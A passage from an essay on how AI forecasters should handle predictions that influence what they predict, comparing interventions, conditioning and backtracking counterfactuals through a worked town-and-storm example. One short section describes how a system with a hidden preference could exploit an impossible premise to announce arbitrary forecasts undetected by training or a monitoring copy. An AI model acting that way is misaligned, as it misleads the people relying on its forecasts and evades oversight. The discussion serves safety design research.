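The more recent designs from LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, apply the intervention to the released prediction instead. Bengio and colleagues give each released prediction its own variable in the causal model, separate from the predictor's internal estimate. The predictor must learn to answer questions of the form "how likely is this event if the released answer is set to q?", written with Pearl's do(). Setting the answer may change the predictor's beliefs about later events, but it must not change its beliefs about the past, which Bengio and colleagues define as the training records and anything that could have caused them. They also exclude from the start any causal model in which a released prediction influences those records.

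To teach this, they suggest training on do() statements generated from small causal diagrams and on toy situations in which a prediction affects the outcome. So far this is a requirement for a system they want to build. A network could learn to parse do() without reliably keeping the past fixed.

Setting the answer to q differs from setting "forecast read" to "no". Suppose the town's diagram has a variable for the forecast itself, with arrows into it from the AI's evidence and workings. Setting the forecast to "warning" removes those arrows but keeps the arrows from the storm and the press to "forecast read". A storm can still stop the newspaper, so the result averages over mornings when people read the warning and mornings when they don't. Setting "forecast read" to "no" removes the arrows into "forecast read" and keeps the arrows into the forecast, so the AI still forecasts whatever its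 evidence supports, but nobody sees the forecast.

The company with a baseline profit of 100 earns that amount if nobody reads the forecast. Publishing a forecast of p leads to a profit of 70 + 0.6p, so the only published forecast that leads to a profit of 100 is 50, which is inaccurate. Asking about every possible q is therefore a good way to find self-consistent forecasts, but it doesn't identify the no-influence forecast.

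It also does not guarantee that a self-consistent forecast exists. When there is none, Bengio and colleagues would let the separate code outside the predictor release the answer that comes closest to being self-consistent. In the epidemic where distancing always works, that answer is a probability of one half. Policymakers then do nothing, many people are infected, and the forecast is off by one half.

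### The prize and the frog

"If you were to output q" can also be given a backtracking reading, since a predictor's output depends on its evidence and training. On that reading, supposing an output of 0.9 suggests that the evidence was strong. To discourage this reading, Fornasiere and colleagues begin their question with "I know you may give a different answer", which invites the predictor to keep its actual evidence and suppose only that the answer is different.

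*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows what goes wrong otherwise. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. The model predicts accurately as long as it only observes the expert. When the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there and predicts success with certainty.

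Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it infers that the prize is in box 1 and again predicts success with certainty. It would have made the same prediction if it had picked box 2. The correct probability is one half, and the model gets it by treating its choice as an intervention, which cuts the arrow from the prize's location to the choice. In symbols, P(prize | choice) = 1 but P(prize | do(choice)) = 1/2.

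Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that it can be corrected. A model can first learn the structure of a task, such as the rules of a game, from plentiful records, and a little further training on the correct distribution then removes the delusion.

The town's AI could make the same mistake. Suppose it learned from years of warnings by a meteorologist who had pressure charts that the AI doesn't have. In those records, warnings are correlated with storms. If the AI writes "warning" and then treats the word as the meteorologist's, it will expect a storm without any evidence.

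If a design that searches for a self-consistent forecast treated its own answer as evidence, every answer would seem to confirm itself, even on a question like tomorrow's weather, which no forecast can influence. Suppose the predictor is well calibrated, meaning that the events it puts at 90% happen 90% of the time. If it learns only that its answer was 0.9, the right probability for the event is 0.9, and the same holds for 0.3 or any other answer. Setting the answer by intervention avoids this problem, because the chance of rain then stays the same for every q.

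Ortega and colleagues find that conditioning and intervening agree in one case, when the model can observe where the prize is and its own choice therefore adds no information. A predictor with access to everything behind its answer would be in a similar position, but only for the answer it actually gives. For any other q, it would have to condition on something its information rules out, which again gives zero divided by zero. An intervention still gives a definite result for such a q, because it replaces the equation that q would have contradicted.

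### A reader outside the no-effect world

Heitzig objects to no-influence forecasts because anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise is false. But the three-step procedure works even with false premises. It can take "everyone read the forecast" as evidence in step 1 and set "forecast read" to "no" in step 2. So the no-influence question makes sense even to someone who has read the answer. The objection could still be that it may be the wrong question, as it is for the founder.

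Heitzig's alternative is for the AI to report a set of probabilities. If people narrow the set to any part of it and act on that part, the resulting probability must still be in the set, and every probability in the set must result from people acting on some part of it. The AI reports the smallest such set, so it doesn't get to choose which set to report.

The empty set is a subset of every set, so the definition also requires a probability for what happens if the AI announces the empty set. Heitzig interprets that as refusing to answer and calls what happens in this no-answer world the "no-information baseline". Every stable set must contain this baseline.

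The baseline, which describes a world in which the AI told the founder nothing, can also determine much of the rest of her report. Her self-consistent forecasts were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, with 0.8 the precarious one. In Heitzig's worked example, the baseline is 0.4. If one starts there and repeatedly replaces the figure with the probability that would result from announcing it, the figures fall towards 0.1. Heitzig proves that if reports must be intervals, and people's reactions meet two fairly mild conditions, the reported interval runs from the baseline to the figure this process approaches, here from 0.1 to 0.4. With the same reactions and a baseline of 0.85, the figures would climb instead, and the founder would be told "0.85 to 0.9".

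The founder isn't in that world either, since she knows from reading "0.1 to 0.4" that the AI didn't refuse. Heitzig can reply that the baseline is only one input, and that the finished report takes the founder's reaction into account, unlike a bare no-influence forecast. That makes the report more useful to her. But the objection then counts against giving people the no-influence forecast as their answer, not against using a world of that kind in the calculation. Bengio and colleagues also need such a world for their safety check, which blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above the odds if the system abstained.

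A refusal differs from an unread forecast because the founder may wonder what it means and her investors may take it badly. An AI might also refuse for reasons relevant to the startup's chances, such as having too little data about the company or finding that the plan looks dangerous. Heitzig excludes inferences from the refusal to those reasons by having the AI treat its report, even an empty one, as an intervention. The baseline is therefore what would happen if this AI, with the evidence it actually has, said nothing for no reason. Like the second resident, who wanted a storm, someone who thinks that AIs don't fall silent for no reason will want a different baseline.

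## Letting the past differ: backtracking

People often reason as the second resident does. Suppose Scotty came to dinner in California this evening. If he were in Australia now, he wouldn't have come to dinner, because nobody can get to Australia that fast. If a baby were eight months older, her parents would have conceived her earlier. Both statements describe a past that differs from the actual one, and both seem plainly true.

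Lewis can treat Scotty the way he treated Stevenson. Moving a man across the Pacific in an instant would take a big miracle, so the imagined world has to diverge from ours before dinner. A photon is a harder case for Lewis. Suppose one leaves a lamp, crosses a vacuum and hits a detector. If it had arrived earlier, it would have left earlier, since nothing travels faster than light. But a single photon travelling faster than light would be a very small miracle, and it would preserve the actual time of departure. Lewis's standards therefore imply that if the photon had arrived earlier, it would have left at the same time and travelled faster than light.

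### Smith on the roof

In *Backtracking counterfactuals, revisited*, Khoo tries to explain when people accept this kind of reasoning. In one example, Smith stands at the edge of a twenty-storey roof with only concrete below him, and then steps back. A friend says that if Smith had jumped, he would have died. Beth disagrees. She reasons that Smith is rational, wants to live and could see what was below, so he would have jumped only if there had been a net, and then he would have lived.

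Beth knows that there was no net. Gallow (2022) discusses a similar exchange in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* and finds that neither speaker appears to have said anything false. One holds fixed the missing net, and the other the lack of a death wish.

On Khoo's theory, every counterfactual has a time at which the imagined history branches off from the actual one. Everything before the branch stays as it was. After it, the same causes have the same effects, and facts raised in the conversation stay true unless the antecedent disrupts them. If the branch comes a second before the jump, it is too late for a net and Smith dies, but if it comes much earlier, someone could still put one up. Beth has just mentioned that Smith is rational, wants to live and can see, and the only way to combine those facts with a jump is to add the net.

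Khoo also explains why most people side with the friend at first. A "would" statement has to hold in all the relevant histories, and fewer histories remain possible as time passes, so the statement generally has a better chance of being true with a late branch. Listeners assume that speakers are trying to say true things, so they choose a late branch unless something points to an earlier one.

A statement about the past can make listeners move the branch back. "There would have been a net" cannot be true if the branch comes too late for a net, so listeners place it earlier and leave it there for whatever the speaker says next. Beth also has to lead up to this claim, which would have sounded absurd if she had begun by saying that there was nothing below Smith.

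The two residents may be misunderstanding each other in the same way. Someone who begins with the things that stop newspapers is inviting everyone to imagine a history that branches off from the actual one before nightfall, when a storm was still possible, while someone who begins with the clear sky is asking for a later branch.

Going back one step can also make it natural to go back another. Khoo imagines someone saying that Smith would have had fun if he had gone to a party, because all his friends were there. But Smith would have gone only if Sue had gone, and she would have gone only to a 1980s party, which Smith hates, so he wouldn't have had fun. However, Smith would have known the theme, so he would have gone only if he had *liked* 1980s parties, and then he would have had fun. In the town, meteorologists would probably have seen a big storm coming, and the shops might have ordered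 extra water. The second resident has to decide whether to count those deliveries too.

Khoo points out that even if Beth's argument is good, the friend's relief isn't a mistake, because Smith really was in danger. Beth has told us what it would have taken to get him to jump, which is useful for other purposes but doesn't measure how dangerous the roof was.

### A past that differs only in microscopic detail

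Some philosophers let the past differ for a reason unrelated to Beth's. Under determinism, if someone had blinked once more while reading a sentence, either the distant past or the laws of nature would have been different. Lewis held that the laws would have been different, but Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, holds the laws fixed and concludes that history would have been at least slightly different all the way back.

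Lewis considered this option but rejected it. Small differences tend to grow, so he thought that a world even slightly unlike ours in the distant past would have become very unlike ours long before the blink. Dorr replies that this growth helps. In our best deterministic theories, a world that starts out close enough to ours stays as close as one likes for as long as one likes. The remaining differences can then grow quickly at the end, in all sorts of directions. Among the lawful worlds that match ours almost perfectly until someone spins a roulette wheel, there should be some where the ball lands on each of the numbers. Dorr expects the same of firing neurons, and an extra blink requires only a few of those. The argument depends on an unproved conjecture from statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles, though the conjecture has a good deal of indirect support.

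Dorr argues for keeping the laws mainly through a story about Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a law of physics that is in fact true. His opponent, Nancy, thinks the law has isolated exceptions. On Lewis's view, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a small miracle would have violated the law, and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake. Frank could also console himself about any foolish act by reasoning that if he hadn't done it, he would have been wrong about physics.

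A follower of Lewis could answer that Dorr's view is just as odd, since it makes the state of the early universe depend on a glass of water. Dorr imagines Lavinia, who has staked her career on the claim that the first million years of history, together with the laws, guarantee an empty spot on this lectern today. A glass of water there would ruin her career, but that seems much less strange, given what she chose to bet on. People can believe and defend a simple law, but nobody could write down a description of the early universe precise enough to rule out a glass of water.

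Another objection to backtracking is that if the past would have been different had someone blinked now, then blinking seems to cause past events. But Lewis's own theory also makes the recent past depend on the present, because it requires a transition period. Dorr therefore argues that neither side can treat this kind of dependence as sufficient for causation.

Holguín and Teitel, in *On the plurality of counterfactuals*, object to the whole dispute over miracles because they think it ignores how much counterfactuals depend on context. Perhaps we hold the laws fixed when we talk about Frank's career and the exact past when we talk about other things. Dorr doubts that the contexts separate so neatly. Someone might remark that with a glass of water, this would have been the fifth debate in a row in which only the defender of the true view had one. That remark relies on both the past debates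 and the law.

The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer reach a similar position from statistical mechanics. *Counterfactuals and the Past Hypothesis* sets out their assumptions:

- The laws that govern particles are deterministic and work equally well in both directions of time.
- The universe began in a highly ordered large-scale state. This is the "past hypothesis".
- All arrangements of particles that fit both this beginning and the present large-scale state are equally probable.

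In *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus*, Loewer (2020) argues that the possible histories then form a tree, with a shared trunk in the past and many branches in the future. Tiny differences among particles, too small to alter anything visible now, determine which branch the world takes. Loewer considers Lewis's account defective and offers this one as a replacement.

Strictly speaking, these are backtracking theories, because they let the past differ. Yet they support the resident who says the night would have been clear. A crack in an old press might have spread faster because some atoms were in slightly different places a month ago. The sky would still have looked the same, and the shops would have closed with the same number of bottles. A storm would have needed clouds, wind and falling pressure, all visible hours before the press was due to run. The forecaster works with weather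 and bottles, so it would have the same data if the past differed only in the positions of atoms.

Microscopic changes are enough to make a press break overnight, but Dorr admits that they can't always bring about the antecedent in time. A comet couldn't have hit Washington yesterday unless it had been far off its actual course for weeks or even years, and then astronomers would have raised the alarm. Dorr suggests that we can still hold fixed the approximate history of the Earth, including what the astronomers noticed.

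For almost any forecast, the choice between Lewis's small miracle and Dorr's microscopically different past makes no practical difference. An odd exception is a forecast about whether a law of physics is ever violated. Lewis's no-effect world could contain a violation merely because nobody read the forecast there, but Dorr's wouldn't. Only full backtracking, which also lets visible causes such as the storm differ, changes what a forecaster may count.

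### Keeping the equations and changing the background

Von Kügelgen and colleagues worked out the first general mathematical theory of full backtracking in structural causal models. They illustrate it with an example from Pearl in which a court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. An intervention that stops one rifleman from shooting changes only that rifleman's behavior, so the other still shoots and the prisoner still dies. Full backtracking instead keeps every equation in place. Since riflemen in this model always obey and rifles never jam, the rifleman could have held fire only if the court had never ordered the execution, and then the prisoner would have lived.

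That case is easy because only one other background is possible, but usually there are many. In the earlier numerical example, Y is X plus noise and Z is X plus Y plus further noise. Suppose that X was 1, Y was 2 and Z was 2. Then the noise in Y must have been 1 and the noise in Z −1. What if Y had been 3?

An intervention leaves X at 1 and raises Z to 3. Backtracking has to find the extra unit of Y somewhere:

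| What accounts for the change in Y | X | Noise in Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the noise | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only X | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Half from each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

All three fit the equations, as do infinitely many others. To choose among them or average over them, the theory adds a probability distribution, P_B(u* | u). If the actual background was u, this distribution gives the weight of each imagined background u*. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call it the backtracking conditional. Multiplying it by the ordinary probability of u gives a probability for every pair of an actual and an imagined background:

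P_B(u*, u) = P(u) × P_B(u* | u).

Let e again be the evidence about what happened, and let x* be the antecedent. The calculation then takes three steps:

1. Keep only the pairs in which the actual background produces e and the imagined background produces x*. Rescale their probabilities so that they add up to one.
2. For each imagined background, add up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it. This leaves a distribution over imagined backgrounds alone.
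3. Run the unchanged equations on those backgrounds and read off the outcome.

Step 1 uses the evidence and the antecedent together, unlike in Pearl's procedure. For the town, the evidence e includes a clear night, a working press and a warning that everyone read, and the antecedent x* is "nobody read the forecast". Each remaining pair combines the actual clear night with an imagined night that had a storm, a breakdown or both. The backtracking conditional determines the weight of each pair.

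In their numerical example, von Kügelgen and colleagues use bell curves centred on the actual values. Let r be the variance allowed for the background of X divided by the variance allowed for the noise in Y. The best estimate is then 1 + r/(1 + r) for X and 3 + r/(1 + r) for Z. The estimate for Z is close to 3, as it would be under an intervention, when X can hardly vary and r is close to 0. It is 3.5 when the two variances are equal, and it approaches 4 when the noise in Y can hardly vary.

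### What counts as close

The theory leaves the backtracking conditional open, but von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest three conditions that it might satisfy:

- *Preference for closeness.* The most probable imagined background is the actual one.
- *Symmetry.* Moving from u to u* is as probable as moving from u* to u.
- *Decomposability.* The imagined value of each background variable depends only on that variable's own actual value. Whether the press was in good order has no bearing on how easily the weather could have been different.

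One way to satisfy the first two conditions is to choose a distance d between backgrounds and make P_B(u* | u) proportional to exp(−d(u*, u)), so that the weight falls quickly as the distance grows. If d is the sum of a separate distance for each variable, the third condition holds too.

Symmetry does not guarantee that imagined backgrounds have the same overall frequencies as actual ones, although von Kügelgen and colleagues state that the two conditions are equivalent. Suppose that one night in ten is stormy, and that an imagined night has a one-in-five chance of having the opposite weather to the actual night. This rule is symmetric, yet 26% of imagined nights are stormy, because there are many more clear nights to turn stormy than stormy nights to turn clear. The bell curves that von Kügelgen and colleagues use also change the frequencies, by spreading the imagined values more widely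 than the actual ones. A designer who wants storms to keep their usual frequency has to impose that separately.

An earlier model by the cognitive scientists Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp does keep it. With some fixed probability, each background variable retains its actual value, and otherwise the model draws a new value at the usual frequencies. Von Kügelgen and colleagues find this too restrictive, because a variable must either copy its actual value or ignore it completely. Their more flexible formula makes the weight of u* proportional to

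P(u*)^α × exp(−β × d(u*, u)),

where α sets how much ordinary frequencies matter and β sets how much resemblance to the actual background matters.

With α at 1 and β at 0, the actual night has no effect on the answer, which is the same as for a visitor who finds no newspaper on the doorstep and knows nothing else. With α at 0, only distance matters. If a storm and a breakdown each count as one change, they get equal weight, even in a town with a hundred storms for every breakdown. Most people who side with the second resident would presumably want a setting between these two.

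Unrelated events, such as the freezer's failure at noon, can also shift, because the bell curves let the noise in Z vary a little even though nothing about Y requires it. A designer who finds this pointless can narrow the curve for that noise until its value hardly changes.

### How far back to go

A backtracking reading can hold part of the past fixed. *Causality Without Causal Models* shows how to move gradually between the two readings by adding facts to the antecedent. Adding the entire actual background rules out backtracking, while adding only some earlier facts allows a limited amount.

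The same paper shows what can go wrong without such limits. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's hits first and shatters it, so most people would say her throw was a cause and his wasn't. But suppose the closest world in which Billy doesn't throw is one in which neither of them does. Then the bottle would have survived if Billy hadn't thrown, and his throw counts as a cause. The town could make the same mistake. If the closest world in which the newspaper is missing also has a storm, and the storm empties the shops, then reading the newspaper can seem to have kept them stocked.

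The town can prevent this by holding the weather fixed and letting the press vary. The forecast can then go unread only if the press breaks down. This violates no equation, the night is still clear, and the water forecast is the same as under an intervention. So someone who dislikes miracles doesn't have to accept the storm if the model contains a harmless cause that could have stopped the newspaper.

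How far back the past must differ also depends on how the antecedent would naturally have come true. Dorr imagines Fred telling Mary on the phone that if he were with her, he would give her a hug. People imagine that he set out earlier and travelled in the normal way. The laws of physics also allow a freak gust of air to carry him to her at the last moment, which would preserve nearly all of the past, but he would probably arrive too bewildered to hug anyone. Historians seem to reason like this too. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite the philosopher Julian Reiss, who argues that historians consider only alternative conditions that were likely at the time, and don't use a miracle to bring about an antecedent.

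In the town example, this standard can support either resident, depending on the press. If the press is old and breaks down every month, an ordinary breakdown is explanation enough and the weather can stay as it was, but a storm may be the more natural explanation for a new press that has never failed.

Sometimes no change to the background can produce the counterfactual without breaking the model's equations. The town's equations, for example, rule out a newspaper that arrives as usual and goes unread. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest giving each variable an extra switch. In its normal position, the variable follows its equation. In any other position, something outside the model sets the value. The designer then decides how easily each switch could have been in a different position, and can weigh a thief stealing the print run alongside other possible causes. If the background stays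 as it was and only the switch for "forecast read" moves, the result is Pearl's intervention. The framework therefore covers both backtracking and interventional readings, and a designer can mix them.

### What a designer gains and has to choose

An imagined world that obeys all the equations could really occur. This matters for a system that learns from data, because its training examples come from a world in which the equations hold. The town's records include mornings without a newspaper when there was a storm or the press was broken, but none when the weather was fine and the press was running. A system must extrapolate to forecast a morning of that last kind. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make a similar point about explaining the decisions of machine-learning models, where researchers want imagined cases to stay close to real data.

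Backtracking also requires less knowledge of how things work than intervening does. A backtracking answer depends only on which outcomes each background produces, while the answer for an intervention also depends on the causal steps in between.

But this is also a weakness, because the town wants to remove one particular effect. Suppose that on some days a rumour spreads, everyone reads the newspaper and everyone hoards water. The newspaper may cause the hoarding by carrying the rumour, or people may hoard whether or not they read it. In both cases, backtracking from "nobody read the newspaper" leads to "there was no rumour", and so to no hoarding. An intervention distinguishes the two cases, because keeping people from reading would stop the hoarding only if the newspaper causes it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept this limitation and present backtracking as an addition to interventions,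 useful mainly for diagnosis. For example, it may help explain why a bank's model refused a loan, but a customer who asks what would happen if they raised their income needs an intervention.

The main drawback is that someone has to choose the measure of closeness. In the numerical example, changing r alone can move the estimate for Z anywhere between 3 and 4. We can learn from records how often storms occur, but not how much the actual clear night should count against that frequency. If the system chose its own measure, it could again pick among answers, which the no-influence question was meant to prevent.

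Von Kügelgen and colleagues reply that using an intervention involves a choice too. It means always accepting a local breach of the equations rather than any change in the background, which is an extreme preference that people who use interventions rarely state. Their theory makes such preferences explicit. This seems a fair answer to anyone who thinks interventions are neutral. It doesn't quite remove the difficulty, because an extreme rule is easy to apply consistently, while a backtracking forecast needs weights that two sensible designers could set differently. The designers would have to fix and publish the weights in advance, so that neither the system nor its owner could adjust them to suit a preferred forecast.

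Fernandes notes in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* that philosophers usually defend a method of evaluating counterfactuals by showing that it matches people's intuitions. This won't help the town much, because its residents' intuitions conflict. Fernandes also asks why we care about counterfactuals, which is easier to answer for a particular user. A shopkeeper who wants to know how much of this morning's rush was due to the warning should assume the night was still clear. An official deciding how much emergency water to store for mornings when no newspaper arrives should include the storms, because many of those mornings will follow one.

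## Which correlated events each reading lets the forecaster use

The shopkeeper and the official want different numbers, and the town is simple enough that we can calculate both. Suppose a storm comes on one night in ten and the press breaks down on one night in twenty, whatever the weather. If either happens, no newspaper appears and nobody reads the forecast. On mornings when nobody reads a forecast, the shops run out of water 60% of the time after a storm and 20% of the time otherwise. A breakdown affects the shops only by keeping people from reading the forecast.

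### The evening before

When the AI makes its forecast in the evening, it doesn't yet know about the night's weather or the press. An intervention sets "forecast read" to "no" and leaves the storm at its usual probability, so the chance that the shops run out is

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24.

Conditioning treats the unread forecast as news about the night:

1. The newspaper appears only if there is neither a storm nor a breakdown, which has probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The chance that nobody reads the forecast is therefore 0.145.
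2. Every storm stops the newspaper, so the chance of a storm *and* an unread forecast is just 0.1. Given that nobody reads the forecast, the chance of a storm is 0.1 / 0.145, or about 0.69.
3. The chance that the shops run out is then 0.69 × 0.6 + 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.476.

The second answer, 0.476, is almost twice the first, 0.24, and the whole difference comes from the storm. The official should use the second, while the first is the better baseline for judging how much a warning adds to an ordinary morning's demand.

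### The same question at breakfast

Suppose the town asks again at breakfast, before the shops open. The AI has learned that the night was clear and that the press ran. Under the intervention reading, it can easily update its answer to 0.20, because there was no storm.

After a clear night with a working press, people always get their newspaper. The premise that they don't get it therefore has probability zero, so conditioning on it gives 0 / 0, which is undefined.

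Backtracking still gives an answer. Lucas and Kemp, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, call the chance that a background variable keeps its actual value "stability". With a stability of 0.8, and new values drawn at the usual frequencies otherwise, the steps for the town are:

1. The actual night was clear, so an imagined storm requires a new draw that happens to come up stormy. That has probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. For a breakdown it is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.
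2. The imagined newspaper appears with probability 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702, so it is missing with probability 0.0298.
3. Given that it is missing, the chance of a storm is 0.02 / 0.0298, or about 0.67.
4. The chance that the shops run out is 0.67 × 0.6 + 0.33 × 0.2, or about 0.47.

The answer barely changes as the imagined night becomes more like the actual one, and it does not approach 0.20. If the chance of a new draw falls from one in five to one in a million, the answer only drops from 0.468 to 0.467. This is because the missing newspaper requires a storm or a breakdown, and although both become rarer on the imagined night, storms stay about twice as common as breakdowns. At a stability of exactly 1, there is no imagined night without a newspaper, so this calculation also gives 0 / 0.

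Stability matters more when the known facts could all still be true under the supposition. In Lucas and Kemp's example, cooking bacon sets off a smoke alarm, which disturbs the neighbours. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues work through a version in which someone cooks bacon half the time. Suppose the bacon was cooked, the alarm went off and the neighbours were annoyed, and we ask whether there would have been bacon if the alarm had stayed silent. The probability is 0.25 if we ignore what actually happened and 0.389 at a stability of 0.5. It approaches 1 as stability approaches 1, because a draught could have kept the smoke away from the alarm while the bacon cooked. In the town, by contrast, a clear night and a working press can't both be true if the newspaper never appeared.

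Lucas and Kemp also treat stability as separate from the choice between intervening and observing. If the town keeps the stability of 0.8 but sets "forecast read" to "no" by intervention, the storm's probability is 0.02 and the answer is 0.208. Letting the weather vary therefore adds only 0.008 to the original 0.20, and the rest of the rise to 0.47 comes from treating the missing newspaper as an observation.

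### How a known fact can change

The three methods react differently as the AI learns more about the night:

| What the AI knows | Chance that nobody reads the forecast | Intervention | Conditioning | Backtracking (stability 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the weather nor the state of the press | 0.145 | 0.24 | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| The press works | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.567 |
| The night is clear | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.316 |
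| The press works and the night is clear | 0 | 0.20 | Undefined | 0.468 |

When the AI knows only that the night is clear, conditioning and intervening give the same figure. If the newspaper is missing on a clear night, the press must have failed, and that doesn't affect the demand for water. Backtracking gives a higher figure because it allows for an imagined storm even though the actual night is clear. The imagined storm has probability 0.02 and the imagined breakdown 0.05, so the newspaper is missing with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069, and 29% of those cases involve a storm.

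Conditioning can't do this because it uses a single world, in which the premise and everything the AI has learned must all be true. Once a storm has probability zero, conditioning on more evidence can't raise that probability. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use pairs of worlds, so a storm in the imagined world doesn't contradict anything the AI has observed in the actual one.

Conditioning also gives strange results as the forecaster learns more. Learning that the press works raises the forecast from 0.476 to 0.60, because only a storm could then have stopped the newspaper. If the forecaster also learns that the night is clear, conditioning gives no answer, because nothing could have stopped it. Under an intervention, only news about the weather changes the forecast, and the weather affects demand while the press does not. This seems a strong reason to use an intervention if the town wants a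 baseline without panic buying.

### Deleting an answer that people will read

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls its question about a deleted output a counterfactual, but the answer is a conditional probability, so the premise has to be consistent with the system's information. This rules out the breakfast question. The evening question is allowed because newspapers sometimes fail to appear, and its answer is 0.476, which takes the storm into account.

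The paper compares the failure to the rule of logic that anything follows from a contradiction. A forecast of x at breakfast only has to satisfy x × 0 = 0. A system with a hidden preference could announce 0.9 and cause a run on the shops, or announce 0.1 and keep people at home, and neither would count as an error in training.

As one remedy, the paper suggests that a guardrail (a check on the system's inputs and outputs) reject any question with an impossible premise, and perhaps also those with extremely improbable ones. The town example shows why extremely improbable premises are a problem too. Suppose the AI allows a chance of one in 10,000 that the weather report was wrong and there was a storm, and one in a million that the press had failed unnoticed. The conditional probability is now defined, at about 0.60. If we swap the two chances, it is about 0.20. The forecast depends almost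 entirely on which of two very unlikely errors is more likely, and probably nobody has measured either chance.

Rejecting such questions is safe, but it means a well-informed system can answer little. An AI that people consult every day has good evidence that they will read its next answer, and the more it learns about how its developers use it, the closer its situation is to the breakfast case. The town could get an answer by withholding the reports about the weather and the press, but that answer would only be the evening's 0.476 again, with the storm again affecting it.

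The paper also proposes running a second copy of the system to judge whether revealing the first copy's answer would cause harm. The second copy might block a forecast that would start a panic, but it doesn't change the answer, so it could still let through an arbitrary number that looked harmless.

The later design by Bengio and colleagues also guarantees a unique conditional probability only if the premise has positive probability. It uses interventions instead for released predictions.

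An intervention avoids dividing by zero, but the analyst still has to supply the outcome's probability under that intervention. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) examines forecasts that are a fixed function of the data, so the same data always produce the same forecast. In general, the analyst then can't use the records to separate the data's own connection with the outcome from the effect of announcing the forecast. The paper compares this to fitting a regression to two inputs that always move together.

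The town's records have a similar gap, with no case of a missing newspaper after a clear night with a working press. The AI can use the 20% from clear nights with a broken press, but only if it assumes that breakdowns affect the shops in no other way. If a missing newspaper made people nervous enough to stock up, that figure would be too high. A related problem, which Heitzig lists as open, is that the AI has an outcome to learn from only for the report it actually made.

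### Heat, storms and water already on order

Events other than storms are also correlated with empty shelves. A heat wave, for example, raises the temperatures in the AI's data and makes people thirsty. Any forecaster should take it into account, since forecasting works by using such shared causes. Intervening on "forecast read" doesn't change the heat or the data, and neither does conditioning on it if heat is unrelated to newspapers.

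Backtracking can needlessly change the heat, just as it can change whether the shop's freezer fails. If one day in ten is hot and the AI knows that today is hot, a stability of 0.8 gives the heat wave a probability of only 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 in the imagined world.

Some events influence the AI's data and also stop the newspaper. Suppose the AI has pressure charts, which show a sharp fall before 80% of storms and before 10% of other nights. On an evening when the pressure falls, the chance of a storm is

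(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17, or about 0.47.

An intervention then gives a forecast of 0.47 × 0.6 + 0.53 × 0.2, or about 0.39. The resident who insists on an intervention therefore still lets the AI use the charts as evidence of a storm, but not the missing newspaper. Conditioning uses both, which raises the chance of a storm to 0.95 and the forecast to 0.58.

For a system whose output someone deletes, the equivalent of the storm is whatever would make them delete it. If developers mostly delete answers that alarm them, and the system doesn't already know whether there is cause for alarm, conditioning on a deletion makes it assign a higher probability to alarming events. A broader premise makes this worse. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers conditioning a model on a world in which nobody ever sees its predictions. A system might infer that such a world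 came about through its developer's bankruptcy or a disaster, and its economic forecasts would then include that event.

Preparations already under way raise a different problem. Suppose the shops watch the same pressure charts and order an extra lorry of water whenever the pressure falls. An AI without the charts should expect a lorry on 17% of mornings. An intervention on "forecast read" doesn't change that figure. Conditioning raises it to 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 58%, because a missing newspaper is evidence of a storm and a storm is evidence that the pressure fell. The earlier answer of 0.476 stays the same, since the 60% figure for stormy mornings already averages over mornings with and without a lorry. A backtracking counterfactual could even include a lorry on a morning when the AI knows that nobody ordered one.

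The AI's own earlier forecasts belong with these preparations. If yesterday's warning left the shelves half empty, today's no-influence forecast should start from half-empty shelves under an intervention, and under conditioning too if the AI knows about the shelves. The forecast leaves out its own influence but still includes the effects of the AI's earlier forecasts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also mentions a more drastic supposition, in which the AI doesn't exist or doesn't affect the rest of the world, so yesterday's panic never happened and the shelves are full. That supposition is the right one for assessing the AI's total effect on the town, but someone deciding how much water to order this morning needs a forecast that starts from the shelves as they are.

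Designers have to be careful about what counts as "already under way". A lorry that set off months after training ended may not have influenced any of the training records. If it didn't, it belongs to the future under the definition that Bengio and colleagues use, and the system is free to revise it when supposing a different forecast. The system will keep the lorry on the road in that supposition only if it has also learned that today's forecast can't affect orders given yesterday.

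### A warning that the AI wrote itself

The AI can also mistake its own words for evidence, as it did when it learned from the meteorologist's records. If the meteorologist warned whenever the pressure fell, an AI that treats its own "warning" as the meteorologist's will put the chance of a storm at 0.47 and the no-influence forecast at 0.39. Charts showing falling pressure would justify those figures, but the AI has no charts. If it had written "no warning", it would have arrived at about 0.21. The right answer in both cases is 0.24.

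Setting "forecast read" to "no" doesn't prevent this mistake, because the AI draws its inference from the forecast's content and would do so whether or not anyone else read the forecast. Preventing the mistake requires a separate intervention on the content, like the one on the choice of box in the example of the prize and the frog.

The mistake can arise inside a single piece of writing. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* gives the example of a language model that produces text naming Maxwell as the author and then receives that text as part of its next input. Similarly, an AI that reasons in writing before it forecasts might note that a storm seems likely and later treat the note as a report.

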